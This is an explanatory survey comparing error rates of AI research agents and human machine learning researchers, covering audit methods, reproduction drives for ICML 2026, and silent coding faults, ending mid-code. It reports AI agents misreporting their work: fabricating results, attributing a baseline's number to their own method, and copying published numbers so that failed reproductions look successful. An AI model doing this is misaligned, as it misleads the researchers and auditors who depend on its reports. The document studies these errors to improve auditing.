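# Errors in machine learning experiments: AI research agents and human researchers compared

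## What an error profile is and how two can be compared fairly

Machine learning researchers propose a way to build or train a model, run it on data, measure how well it does and publish the measurement. Since about 2024, software has been able to do much of this work too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines AI agents as language models connected to tools and run in a loop. A research agent is one that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human help. Papers from such systems have already passed peer review, with varying degrees of human help. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) cites acceptances at workshops of ICLR 2025 and at the main conference of ACL 2025, both well-known venues.

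Human research has a long record of software bugs, inflated scores and results that nobody else can reproduce. Recent audits of agent-written papers also find many errors. Comparing a single failure rate from each group almost never shows which is worse, mostly because auditors examine the two groups in different ways.

A comparison of AI research agents and human researchers should use each group's *error profile*, which is how often the group makes each kind of error, how serious those errors are, and how often somebody catches them.

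### Where errors enter an experiment

Suppose someone wants to know whether a new training method produces a more accurate image classifier than the old method (the *baseline*). The work has six steps, and each can go wrong in a different way.

| Step | What the researcher does | One way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixes what the experiment should decide: does the new method raise accuracy? | The work drifts to an easier question, such as whether the new method trains faster |
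| Data split | Divides the images into a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set for the final score | Copies of one photograph land in both the training set and the test set |
| Code | Implements both methods and the scoring | The new method's extra term never enters the training objective, so both arms run the old method |
| Runs | Trains each method several times from different random starting points, called seeds | The baseline trains for half as long as the new method |
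| Analysis | Averages the scores and asks whether the gap exceeds the noise | A half-point gap counts as progress although seeds of the same method differ by a full point |
| Write-up | Reports the numbers and what they mean | The best single seed appears in the table as the average of five |

The error taxonomy in *FIRE-Bench* (2026) follows nearly the same steps, with categories for planning, implementation, execution and analysis, plus one for system failures such as a broken software environment. In this benchmark, agents receive the research question of a published paper and try to rediscover its finding.

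The step matters because it determines who can see the error later. A careful reader can spot a drifted question in the paper, but the missing term shows up only in the code. The short baseline run may show up only in the *run log* (the recorded commands, outputs and files of the experiment).

### Names for what went wrong

The usual vocabulary mixes up two things, the mechanism of an error and the conduct behind it.

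An *honest error* is a mistake made without intent to mislead, such as a bug or a misread table. A *questionable practice* is a permissible choice that biases the result if researchers don't disclose it. The standard example is *post-hoc selection*, which means running several analyses or experiments and reporting the best without saying so. Luo and colleagues compare it to training on the test data, or to p-hacking, which is trying analyses until one looks statistically significant.

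*Fabrication* means reporting a result or step that never existed, such as a user study nobody carried out. The term applies whether the author lied or filled a gap in a draft and forgot about it.

*Misattribution* means reporting a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's paper on quantum computing that reports a fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method, although in the agent's own files that value belongs to the baseline run. An auditor who searches the files for the number will find it and accept the claim. Conversely, a number missing from the files may still be genuine, because the agent may have computed it without saving it.

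*Data leakage* happens when information from the test data, or anything else unavailable at prediction time, reaches the model and inflates its score. The term refers only to the mechanism, so it covers both honest errors, such as the duplicated photographs in the table, and questionable practices, such as tuning a model against the test set despite knowing better. The categories in an audit that sorts errors by mechanism therefore won't match those in an audit that sorts them by conduct, even if both audits cover the same papers.

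### More errors, or different ones

AI agents and human researchers can differ in their total number of errors and in their mix of error types. Comparing totals requires weights, since a mislabelled axis and an invented result shouldn't count equally. The two groups can differ in one respect but not the other, as in this invented table of errors per 100 studies.

| Kind of error (invented figures) | Severity weight | Group A | Group B |
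|---|---|---|---|
| Coding bug | 1 | 30 | 15 |
| Post-hoc selection | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Data leakage | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Fabricated result | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Total, unweighted | | 63 | 40 |
| Total, weighted | | 111 | 98 |

Group B makes fewer errors than group A by either total, but it fabricates nine times as often. Fabrication accounts for under 2% of group A's errors and more than 20% of group B's. A reviewer who has only seen group A's work would be unlikely to look for it.

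The result of the weighted comparison also depends on the choice of weights. If a fabricated result weighs 10 instead of 5, the totals become 116 and 143, and group B becomes the worse one. The order flips at a weight of about 6.6, and whether 6.6 is too high can't be determined by measurement. A claim that one group errs more therefore has to come with its weights or hold under any reasonable choice of them, while a claim about the mix of error types doesn't need weights.

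### Why published rates rarely compare

The most basic obstacle to a fair comparison is that studies use different denominators. Some count errors per paper, others per claim, per run or per task. If a paper makes 20 claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, then 64% of such papers contain at least one wrong claim, so the same work has an error rate of 5% per claim and 64% per paper. Real data show a similar gap. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that on *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark whose judge audited agents' papers with their full working files, 114 of 135 submissions (84%) failed the integrity check, but only 469 of 2,376 individual criteria (20%) failed.

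Selection also affects the comparison. A human paper usually reaches an auditor after its authors have dropped failed projects and rechecked the result, and after referees have rejected some competing papers. The auditor can therefore find only *surviving errors*, those still present after the author's own checks and outside review. Agent outputs often reach the auditor unfiltered, including runs that a person would have discarded. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a study in which only ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work. An error rate over all 37 would measure something different from an error rate over the ten, and only the second would resemble what the literature records about humans.

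Auditors also have different evidence to work with. Agents leave run logs, which auditors use. In ordinary publishing, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out, nobody outside the team has the outputs of the runs, so an auditor of human work typically has the paper and perhaps some code. One exception is the drive described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which uses coding agents to try to reproduce the major claims of papers from a leading machine learning conference.

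This difference in evidence is large enough to hide most real differences between groups. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether research projects by AI systems contained methodological flaws. On a balanced set of cases, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with logs and code. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, inserted errors into the record of an agent's research and asked people to review it. Some reviewers had an AI audit agent with access to the complete run records, and others had only the paper and the code. The proportion of findings that matched an inserted error was nine times as high in the group with the audit agent. Because that group had an AI assistant as well as the records, the study can't show how much of the gap came from the records alone. Still, auditors often have both when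 they review agents' work and neither when they review older human papers.

Results depend on the grader, even when the evidence is the same. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second AI judge re-grade 30 agent submissions with the same rubric. It passed twelve on integrity, while the original judge had passed six.

### Correcting for what an audit misses

Arithmetic can correct some of this. The correction depends mainly on *audit sensitivity*, the share of real errors that a checking method finds, but also on the false-alarm rate, the share of sound studies that the method wrongly flags.

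Here is an invented example. Agents and humans are equally error-prone: in both groups, 40% of studies contain a serious error. Both sets of auditors wrongly flag 5% of the sound studies. The agents' auditors have logs and find 80% of the errors. The humans' auditors have only the paper and find 25%. The observed rate is the errors found plus the false alarms:

- Agents, audited with logs: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.35
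- Humans, audited from the paper: 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.13

Someone who reads the two audits side by side will conclude that agents are almost three times as error-prone (35% against 13%), when there is no difference at all. Solving the same equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed − false alarms) / (sensitivity − false alarms)

For the agents this is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.40, and for the humans it is (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.40, so there is no longer a gap between them.

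The invented sensitivities are plausible. Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise three trials in medical publishing in which experimenters planted errors or weaknesses in a manuscript and sent it to human reviewers. On average, the reviewers found two of eight in one trial, about a third of ten in another, and 2.6 of nine in the last, a range of about 25% to 33%. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports higher figures for two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, that checked attempts to reproduce published results against evidence from the actual runs. Scored against human labels on 818 outcomes, recall (the usual machine learning word for sensitivity) was 79.5% for Codex and 61.5% for Claude.

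The 5% false-alarm rate is more optimistic. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Chelate and Heuer found that language models reviewing statistical scripts almost always caught planted flaws but also flagged 17–50% of the correct scripts. With a 50% false-alarm rate, an auditor that misses nothing would report errors in 70% of studies when only 40% have them. Many audits instead publish precision, the share of flags that are right, which can't replace the false-alarm rate in the formula. In the invented example, both auditors have the same false-alarm rate, but their precision is 91% and 77% because one finds more real errors.

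The correction is weak mainly for the human rate, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. If the true sensitivity of the paper-only audit were 20% instead of 25%, the corrected human rate would be 53%; if it were 30%, the rate would be 32%. The same five-point error in the sensitivity of the audit with logs would move the agents' rate only between 38% and 43%. The division also magnifies sampling noise. With 100 studies in each group, the 95% margin of error around the corrected rate is about 12 percentage points for the agents and 33 for the humans, so a corrected rate from a weak audit can be unbiased but too imprecise to be useful.

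The formula also doesn't correct for selection. Suppose that 40% of submitted human papers are flawed, and that referees reject the quarter of these whose errors they notice, along with 5% of the sound papers. The share of flawed papers then falls only to 34%. If published human work has far fewer errors than raw human work, the reduction probably happens before submission, where nobody counts the errors.

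Comparing the mix of error types also requires knowing a reviewer's sensitivity to each type, not just its overall sensitivity. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark of errors planted in machine learning and astrophysics papers, the coding agent Claude Code, writing free-form reviews, found about 9% of the errors of one type and 44% of another. If the two types were equally common, its reviews would make one appear about five times as common as the other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and a set of AI systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. An audit by these systems would find very few omissions in anybody's work, but that would not show that omissions are rare.

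### What each study design can show

The best design for comparing agents with humans is the *matched comparison*, in which both get the same question and materials and the same judges apply the same standard to both. If every attempt counts, this design solves the problems of denominator, selection and evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) came close to it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished human papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training. The original authors judged the agents' papers and rejected both. But two papers are too few to estimate a rate, and the judges had written the human papers themselves.

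*FIRE-Bench* scales better but is a less closely matched comparison. It gives agents questions from published papers and scores their answers against the human researchers' conclusions. This scoring treats the humans as correct by construction, so an agent loses the point when it is right and the original paper is wrong. These results can describe the agents' mix of errors, but they don't show whether humans would have done better.

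Another source of evidence is mixed teams, where humans and agents work on one project and a shared record tracks who introduced, found and fixed each error. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several helper agents. The lead agent introduced the most errors. The human's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and inaccurate estimates. Because the same record covered everyone's errors, this is decent evidence about how the kinds of errors differ. It is poor evidence about who is more error-prone, because the human and the agents did different jobs. The human almost never made a fix, and whoever does most of the work has the most chances to get something wrong. The evidence also comes from an X-ray facility, not from machine learning.

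The weakest basis for comparison is a pair of separate audits, one of humans and one of agents, done by different people with different methods. Most of the available evidence is of this kind. Such audits become usable once their denominators agree and somebody has measured each audit's sensitivity. Without that, a twofold or threefold difference between them is not evidence that the groups differ, since the invented example produced a gap that size with no real difference behind it. A twentyfold gap is harder to attribute to the audits alone, as is a kind of error that turns up constantly in one group and never in the other despite a decent search in both.

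Planted errors don't fit on this ladder, because the experimenter made them and the result doesn't show who tends to make such errors. They measure detection, which the correction needs. Litvak's best system found 71 of the 100 errors and the worst found 30, so the choice of auditor alone could more than double an observed rate. However, Litvak didn't measure false positives, which the formula also needs, and notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. Planted errors may be easier to find. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* cites 2025 tests by Son and colleagues in which no model found more than 21.1% of real errors grave enough to need a published correction, though those models were older, which explains part of the gap from 71%. If planted errors are easier to find, sensitivities measured on them are too high, and true rates estimated with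 them are too low.

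## How often human machine learning research goes wrong

Nobody has measured an overall error rate for human machine learning research. Each study checks only whether the numbers printed in a paper are consistent, whether the experiments give the same result when rerun, or whether the code does what the paper describes. The share of papers with a problem ranges from about a quarter to all of them across studies, and much of that variation comes from what each study counts as a problem.

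Only papers from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, can safely be treated as human work, because many researchers have since used language models to write text and code.

### Before AI assistance was common

Papers about classifiers often report enough numbers for readers to check that they are consistent. For example, a classifier that predicts which files in a program contain bugs produces four counts: buggy files it found, buggy files it missed, false alarms, and clean files it correctly passed. Precision, recall and accuracy are all calculated from these counts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 files have bugs. If the classifier's recall is 80% and its precision is 50%, it found 80 buggy files, missed 20 and raised 80 false alarms, so its accuracy must be 90%. If the paper reports 95%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

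Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, ran checks of this kind on 49 papers about predicting software bugs, which together reported 2,456 results. They found demonstrable errors in 22 papers (45%). Sixteen had inconsistent counts and seven had statistical errors, with one paper in both groups. Some of these may be trivial typing mistakes. But the checks catch only mistakes that are visible in the paper, so they would miss a bug that inflated every score consistently. The 45% is therefore a minimum for these 49 papers, but they all come from one specialty.

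Data leakage usually leaves no contradiction for such a check to find. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed fields that use machine learning as a tool and found 17 in which earlier reviewers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. The survey gathered only cases that somebody had already found, so these counts don't show how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars, some of which claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such claim failed because of leakage, and the corrected models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

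In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). The other 93 papers aren't necessarily wrong. When Raff wrote to authors for help, he reproduced about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of those whose authors didn't. The papers may have left out details that only the authors could supply, or authors with solid results may be more likely to answer. Raff also chose the papers and did the work himself, so his rate partly reflects his own interests and skill.

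NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, started a programme in 2019 to improve reproducibility. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that encouraged authors to submit code, a checklist of experimental details, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The share of accepted papers with code rose from just under half in 2018 to about three quarters. Volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, but they picked the papers themselves, so the programme doesn't provide a failure rate for the conference. The challenge became an official track of the conference in 2026 (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026).

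A result can also be reproducible and still give a false impression of progress if it was compared with a weak baseline. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural network methods for recommending products or films, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods, once properly tuned, often beat six of those seven.

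Researchers can mistake the effect of a random seed for a difference between algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' averages. A researcher who compares two methods with five runs each could therefore report an improvement that doesn't exist. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in published research.

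### What a failed reproduction can mean

Recent audits are much larger because coding agents do the rerunning. Their headline numbers often combine outcomes that support very different conclusions:

| Outcome | Example | What follows for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody could test it | The code isn't public, or the provider has withdrawn a model that the experiment needs | Nothing, except that others can't check it |
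| Reduced-scale test | An agent tries ten problems on a small model | Weak evidence in either direction |
| Failed reproduction | The code runs but produces a different number | Doubt, until someone finds the cause |
| Shown wrong | A counterexample breaks a theorem, or the released files contradict a stated number | The claim is false as written |

The measured failure rate can change several-fold depending on which cases are counted. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had an agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before a conference called STAI-X published them. Authors first filled in a form stating which results their code should reproduce and what might prevent it. The agent's check was unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results (64%), but 68 of those required nothing from the authors. For instance,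 the code might need more computing time than the conference could pay for, or privacy rules might keep the data closed. The other 17 required clarification or repair, as did three of the 48 results that were checked successfully, for a total of 20 (15%).

The same audit therefore gives a failure rate of 64%, or 15% if only results that needed the authors' attention are counted. The 15% figure depends on a lenient rule that let authors declare in advance that a result wouldn't reproduce. After the authors responded, reviewers closed all 20 issues they had raised, although for some papers nobody confirmed a full reproduction.

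Few claims reach the last row of the table, partly because showing that a paper is wrong takes work that conferences seldom reward. *Position* (2025) argues that conferences should open a track for refutations and critiques. It lists prominent papers that reputable researchers have publicly contested, including one that won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. Nobody knows how many papers would be on the list if critics had examined them all equally closely.

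### Three audits of ICML 2026

ICML has had more of its papers rerun than any other conference covered here. Three groups audited its 2026 papers and got very different figures.

The Hugging Face drive ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, gives the totals. With their coding agents, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks (public records of a reproduction attempt), which covered 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims taken from them. An automated judge then scored the logbooks:

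- 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim.
- 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully.
- 23% had at least one claim that a logbook falsified or that remained contested.
- On 242 papers (11%), independent teams reached conflicting results.

These groups overlap because a paper can have one verified claim and one falsified claim. The 49% with no verified claim isn't a failure rate, since Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing materials and tests at limited scale. The 11% probably understates how often teams disagree, because teams can only conflict when at least two of them try the same paper.

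Reviewers of the results confirmed some of the problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness and a mismatch between the training objective in a paper and the one in its code. In another paper, padding tokens (filler symbols that make texts equal in length) had distorted the evaluation. Some authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

Other verdicts rest on much less evidence. Hugging Face told agents to attempt a reproduction even without code or data. They could use a toy setup if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, provided they labelled it. They could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one, unless the model was the paper's own contribution, and this didn't count as a toy setup. A claim may therefore have been verified on a different model from the one in the paper.

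One participant's page, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, describes a toy test on ten maths problems that compared a model's first answers with repeated attempts. The participant called this a "faithful" proxy for claims about improved reasoning. With ten problems, each answer moves the score by ten percentage points, so the test couldn't detect an improvement of three or four points.

Falsified claims vary just as much. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant marked all six of one paper's claims as false by recalculating figures from the paper's tables, without running a model. For example, the paper reported a drop of 45%, but the participant calculated about 35%. If the participant is right, the paper misstates its results, which is the kind of error Shepperd and colleagues looked for, but that isn't evidence that repeating the experiment would give different results.

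SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited all 168 papers that ICML 2026 chose for oral presentation, about 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account, 104 of the papers had public code, and SAI's system completed 105 reproductions. Huxiu doesn't explain the extra one. The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight. It reproduced 28–30% of the claims in the median paper. After SAI excluded experiments that never started, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to 42–50%.

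Press reports use different totals to calculate the share of papers in the top group. Huxiu compares the eight best papers with the 105 reproductions, which gives 7.6%. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* compares them with the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims, which gives 8.7%. Using all 168 papers would give 4.8%, but would count papers nobody could test as failures. Qazinform also writes that the system reproduced "more than two" claims in 34 papers, while Huxiu puts the threshold at more than 40% of claims. These thresholds are equivalent only for papers with five, six or seven claims. None of these figures supports a headline that 92% of the papers are wrong.

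Two of SAI's examples show the difference between a false claim and an untestable one. One paper claimed that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the numbers a model learns), but in the released model 6.31% had been trained, about eight times as many. Anyone can see this from the files without rerunning anything. Another paper reported a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its public code contained neither the judge nor any script to produce the table. The scores may be accurate, but readers can't use that code to check them.

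The third audit, *ReproBridge*, reports a much higher success rate. It started from 742 ICML 2026 spotlight papers, of which 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. It sampled 50 of these at random, then dropped 14 because of missing materials, computing needs or dependence on closed models. For the remaining 36, the reruns gave compatible numbers for 1,029 of 1,463 results (70.3%). The other 434 include both real disagreements and results that nobody could run.

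Part of the gap between 70% and 8% comes from counting individual claims in one case and whole papers in the other. If each claim has an independent 70% chance of reproducing, a paper with five claims has only a 17% chance that all five do. But this doesn't explain SAI's median of about 30%, which also counts claims. Selection explains some of the remaining gap, since *ReproBridge* removed papers with known obstacles, and SAI's median rises when experiments that couldn't run are excluded. *ReproBridge* also counts single numbers for a paper's own method in its main tables and leaves out the baselines, while a claim that one method beats another usually requires several numbers to reproduce.

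Money limits all of these audits. SAI estimated a median cost of about $8,900 to fully rerun an oral paper at public cloud prices. Seventeen papers would cost over $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. Hugging Face offered its first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. Even if most of the Hugging Face papers were far cheaper to run than the orals, many agents had little choice but to test at a reduced scale.

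### Whether shared code means reproducible results

Papers that share code are easier to check, so researchers have used code sharing to estimate reproducibility without running anything. These estimates depend on small replication studies. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) began with 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't obtain. They reproduced six of the remaining 22 fully and five partly, so half were at least partly reproduced. This rate was 86% for articles that shared code and data, and 33% for those that shared only data. These percentages would fit six of seven articles and five of fifteen, in which case one more failure would have cut the first rate by 14 points.

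*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers far more papers, 56,800 from five leading AI conferences. It tracks seven documentation practices but doesn't test the papers. The share of papers with both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The study applies reproduction rates from an earlier study to estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64% over the same period.

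The first trend is a count, but the second is an inference that assumes papers sharing code now reproduce as often as those that shared it in the earlier study. That assumption may not hold, because when few authors published their code, those who did were probably the most confident in it, whereas once sharing becomes normal, careless authors share too.

The 2026 audits support the doubt. Almost every paper that SAI reran had public code, but missing files, broken software dependencies and incomplete instructions were among the most common obstacles, whereas Gundersen and colleagues had found that poor code documentation didn't matter as long as the code was available. Human replicators may have been more willing to repair what they received. The measures also differ, because Gundersen and colleagues counted partial success while SAI scored the share of claims. Even so, the 64% estimate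 looks more like an upper end than a typical value.

### Errors in the paper and in the code

Other audits rerun few or no experiments and look for mistakes in the published work. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) checked 2,500 published papers with a tool built from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model. The checker first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculations, then tries to remove false alarms in a second pass. The average number of flagged mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. Qazinform repeats the NeurIPS figures correctly but describes them as mistakes found and omits the checker's error rate.

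To measure the checker's precision, Bianchi and colleagues took 60 papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake and reviewed all 316 flags by hand. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average. If both figures hold for every paper, the NeurIPS 2025 average becomes 5.9 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about eight real mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the precision comes only from papers the checker had flagged for potentially serious mistakes, and the recall comes from planted mistakes.

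Most of these mistakes are minor and don't concern experiments. Mathematics accounts for 54% of them, and tables and figures for only 9.3%, which is less than one flagged mistake for every two papers. The checker had instructions to ignore experimental design, so it wouldn't report a weak baseline or too few seeds. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers, but that figure is not very informative because the average was nearly five flags per paper. The share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake, one that could change a result or its interpretation, is a better measure of harm. That share was 23.8% at ICLR, 30.8% at NeurIPS and 36.0% at the journal TMLR.

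The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose over time even when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper, so the long appendices now common in papers don't fully explain the increase. Denser papers, hurried authors and AI-written text could each have contributed, but the count doesn't show how much.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used a code-auditing agent, AuditOwl, to examine 100 randomly chosen empirical papers from NeurIPS 2025. The agent could retrieve code for 87 of them, in which it reported 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of the discrepancies as medium or high severity. Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. The most common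 problems were incomplete code and differences between what the paper describes and what the code does, but the agent also found bugs and serious flaws in method.

AuditOwl could find the code behind every result it tried to trace in only 8% of the papers. An audit that checked only whether a paper has code would pass 87% of them.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two of the fifteen reviewers judged each paper independently, then compared notes. The reviewers looked for nine pitfalls, such as not stating the model version used, and found at least one in every paper. Five pitfalls, including data leakage, each appeared in more than 20% of the papers. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers identified.

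That 100% rate doesn't mean that every paper had a wrong result. The reviewers could label a pitfall "likely present" without proof, for example when the test data had been online before the developer trained the model. Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid because companies don't disclose their training data. But leakage of test data into training can raise a model's score by an amount that could easily be mistaken for the success of a new method. When Evertz and colleagues put 20% of the test data into a model's fine-tuning data, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

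### When agents measure human errors

AI agents produced most of the recent data on human error rates, and they make mistakes too. In the Hugging Face drive, further review overturned some of the reported falsifications. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers withdrew a verdict against a paper because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Even a low rate of such mistakes matters when each paper contains many claims. The drive extracted about 16 claims per paper. If every claim were true, and agents tested all 16 independently and wrongly falsified 1.6% of them, 23% of papers would still have at least one falsified claim. Abid happens to report the same share for falsified and contested claims together. The agents must have done better than this scenario, since authors confirmed some of the errors and many claims never got a decisive test.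 But the calculation shows why the reported 23% can't be used to estimate how many papers contain a false claim.

Agents can also make human research look better than it is. Dong and colleagues cite SocSci-Repro-Bench, a social science benchmark in which agents sometimes copied numbers from the paper when missing materials prevented a reproduction. An audit that accepted those numbers would record a successful reproduction when none had been run. They also cite tests in which another system reached different conclusions when it audited the same materials again.

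The checkers used in audits also keep changing. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI checkers on errors in policy evaluation papers. The first reasoning models, about 18 months earlier, had found around 30% of the errors, while the best model in July 2026 found 99% on the benchmark's single-error set. The test didn't cover machine learning papers, but if a checker's recall rose from 60% to 99%, it would find 65% more real errors in the same papers. Audits from different years therefore can't show a trend unless someone reruns the same checker on all the papers, as Bianchi and colleagues did.

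### When "human" papers are partly AI-written

Comparing agents with humans requires papers that humans wrote, and recent papers can't be assumed to be human-written. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports hundreds of apparently hallucinated citations in papers at one AI conference. People misspell references and cite papers they haven't read, but they seldom cite a work that doesn't exist, so an invented citation is good evidence that a language model helped with the bibliography. It isn't evidence that a model ran the experiments, and a paper with perfect references may have had far more AI help.

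The headline of the same article wrongly suggests that ICML 2026 rejected papers because their authors had used AI to write them. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by conference officers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), reports that ICML rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because 506 reviewers linked to them had broken the rules on using language models in reviews. The number doesn't measure how many papers AI helped to write, but it shows that the outside review of human papers is no longer purely human.

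AI assistance can remove errors from papers as well as add them. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, cited by Qazinform, 35% said that a Google tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback had led them to run more experiments before submission. An AI-assisted paper may contain invented references that the researchers would never have written themselves, but fewer calculation errors than they would have made alone. This makes it hard to predict whether the error rate in recent papers is higher or lower than that of unaided researchers. It is also harder to tell how common each type of human error is, because an invented citation in a recent paper may be counted as a human error even though a model produced it.

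Running current checkers on old papers is one way around the authorship problem. Bianchi and colleagues have in effect done this, and their checker flagged 4.1 mistakes per paper for ICLR 2018 and 3.8 for NeurIPS 2021. Once corrected for the checker's precision and recall, these are probably the best available counts of textual errors in purely human machine learning papers. The checker may still have an advantage with older work. It flagged a 2018 paper for overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold, and because it had no search tool, the true size must have come from its training.

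Old experiments are harder to rerun because software changes and companies retire models. By July 2026, four of the ICML 2026 oral papers depended on models that were no longer available.

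## Coding mistakes, incomplete implementations and data leakage

Humans and agents both write buggy code, and the harm a bug does depends largely on whether it crashes the program. A crash produces an error message and no result, so somebody has to fix the bug before there is anything to report. A *silent fault* lets the program finish and return a plausible number, which makes this kind of coding error the most likely to end up in a paper.

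### Faults that return a plausible number

The public code for a NeurIPS 2025 paper on LayerNorm Scaling contains a good example. The method changes how a language model normalises the signals passing between its layers, and users turn it on by setting an option to `LNS`. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published results, show the lines that matter:

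```python
norm_type = os.getenv('NORM_TYPE', 'pre').lower()   # 'LNS' becomes 'lns'
...
elif norm_type == 'LNS':                            # so this is never true
```

Because of this fault, the training script never applies the method, so anyone who runs it gets the ordinary model's score under the new method's name. An older copy of the code, in the paper's supplement, used a lowercase name that did match. Somebody probably introduced the fault later by renaming the option, so the published results may well be sound.

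Comparing the output with the published number wouldn't have exposed the fault. The paper reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent that found the fault repaired it and measured 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without. On the same setup, the broken script would therefore have produced about 25.07, which is closer to the published 25.76 than the repaired code's 24.93.

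Salunkhe and colleagues describe similar faults in two other repositories. One training script accepts a value for a setting called gamma but never passes it on, so the model trains with 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.9. Another script treats any text given for its on/off options as "on", even "False". These papers date from 2025, so AI may have helped write the code, but programmers made mistakes like these long before language models existed.

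Even a crash can go unnoticed. In one of the benchmark's runs, the authors' program crashed because it couldn't write to a folder, but it returned the exit code for success. The agent noticed the crash only because it read the printed output. In another run, incompatible versions of two software packages silently corrupted a robotics dataset, and the agent found the problem only after training on it.

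### How a scaler leaks test data

Data leakage is usually a silent fault too, and a hard one to notice, because few people look for a bug when the score is good. A common version involves a *scaler*, which puts all the columns of a table on a similar scale so that no column dominates merely because its units are small. The scaler has to learn each column's range from some rows, and the leak comes from letting it see the test rows:

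```python
# Leaky: the scaler learns its ranges from every row
X = MinMaxScaler().fit_transform(X)
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
model = KNeighborsClassifier(1).fit(X_train, y_train)
print(model.score(X_test, y_test))

# Sound: the scaler learns its ranges from the training rows only
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
scaler = MinMaxScaler().fit(X_train)
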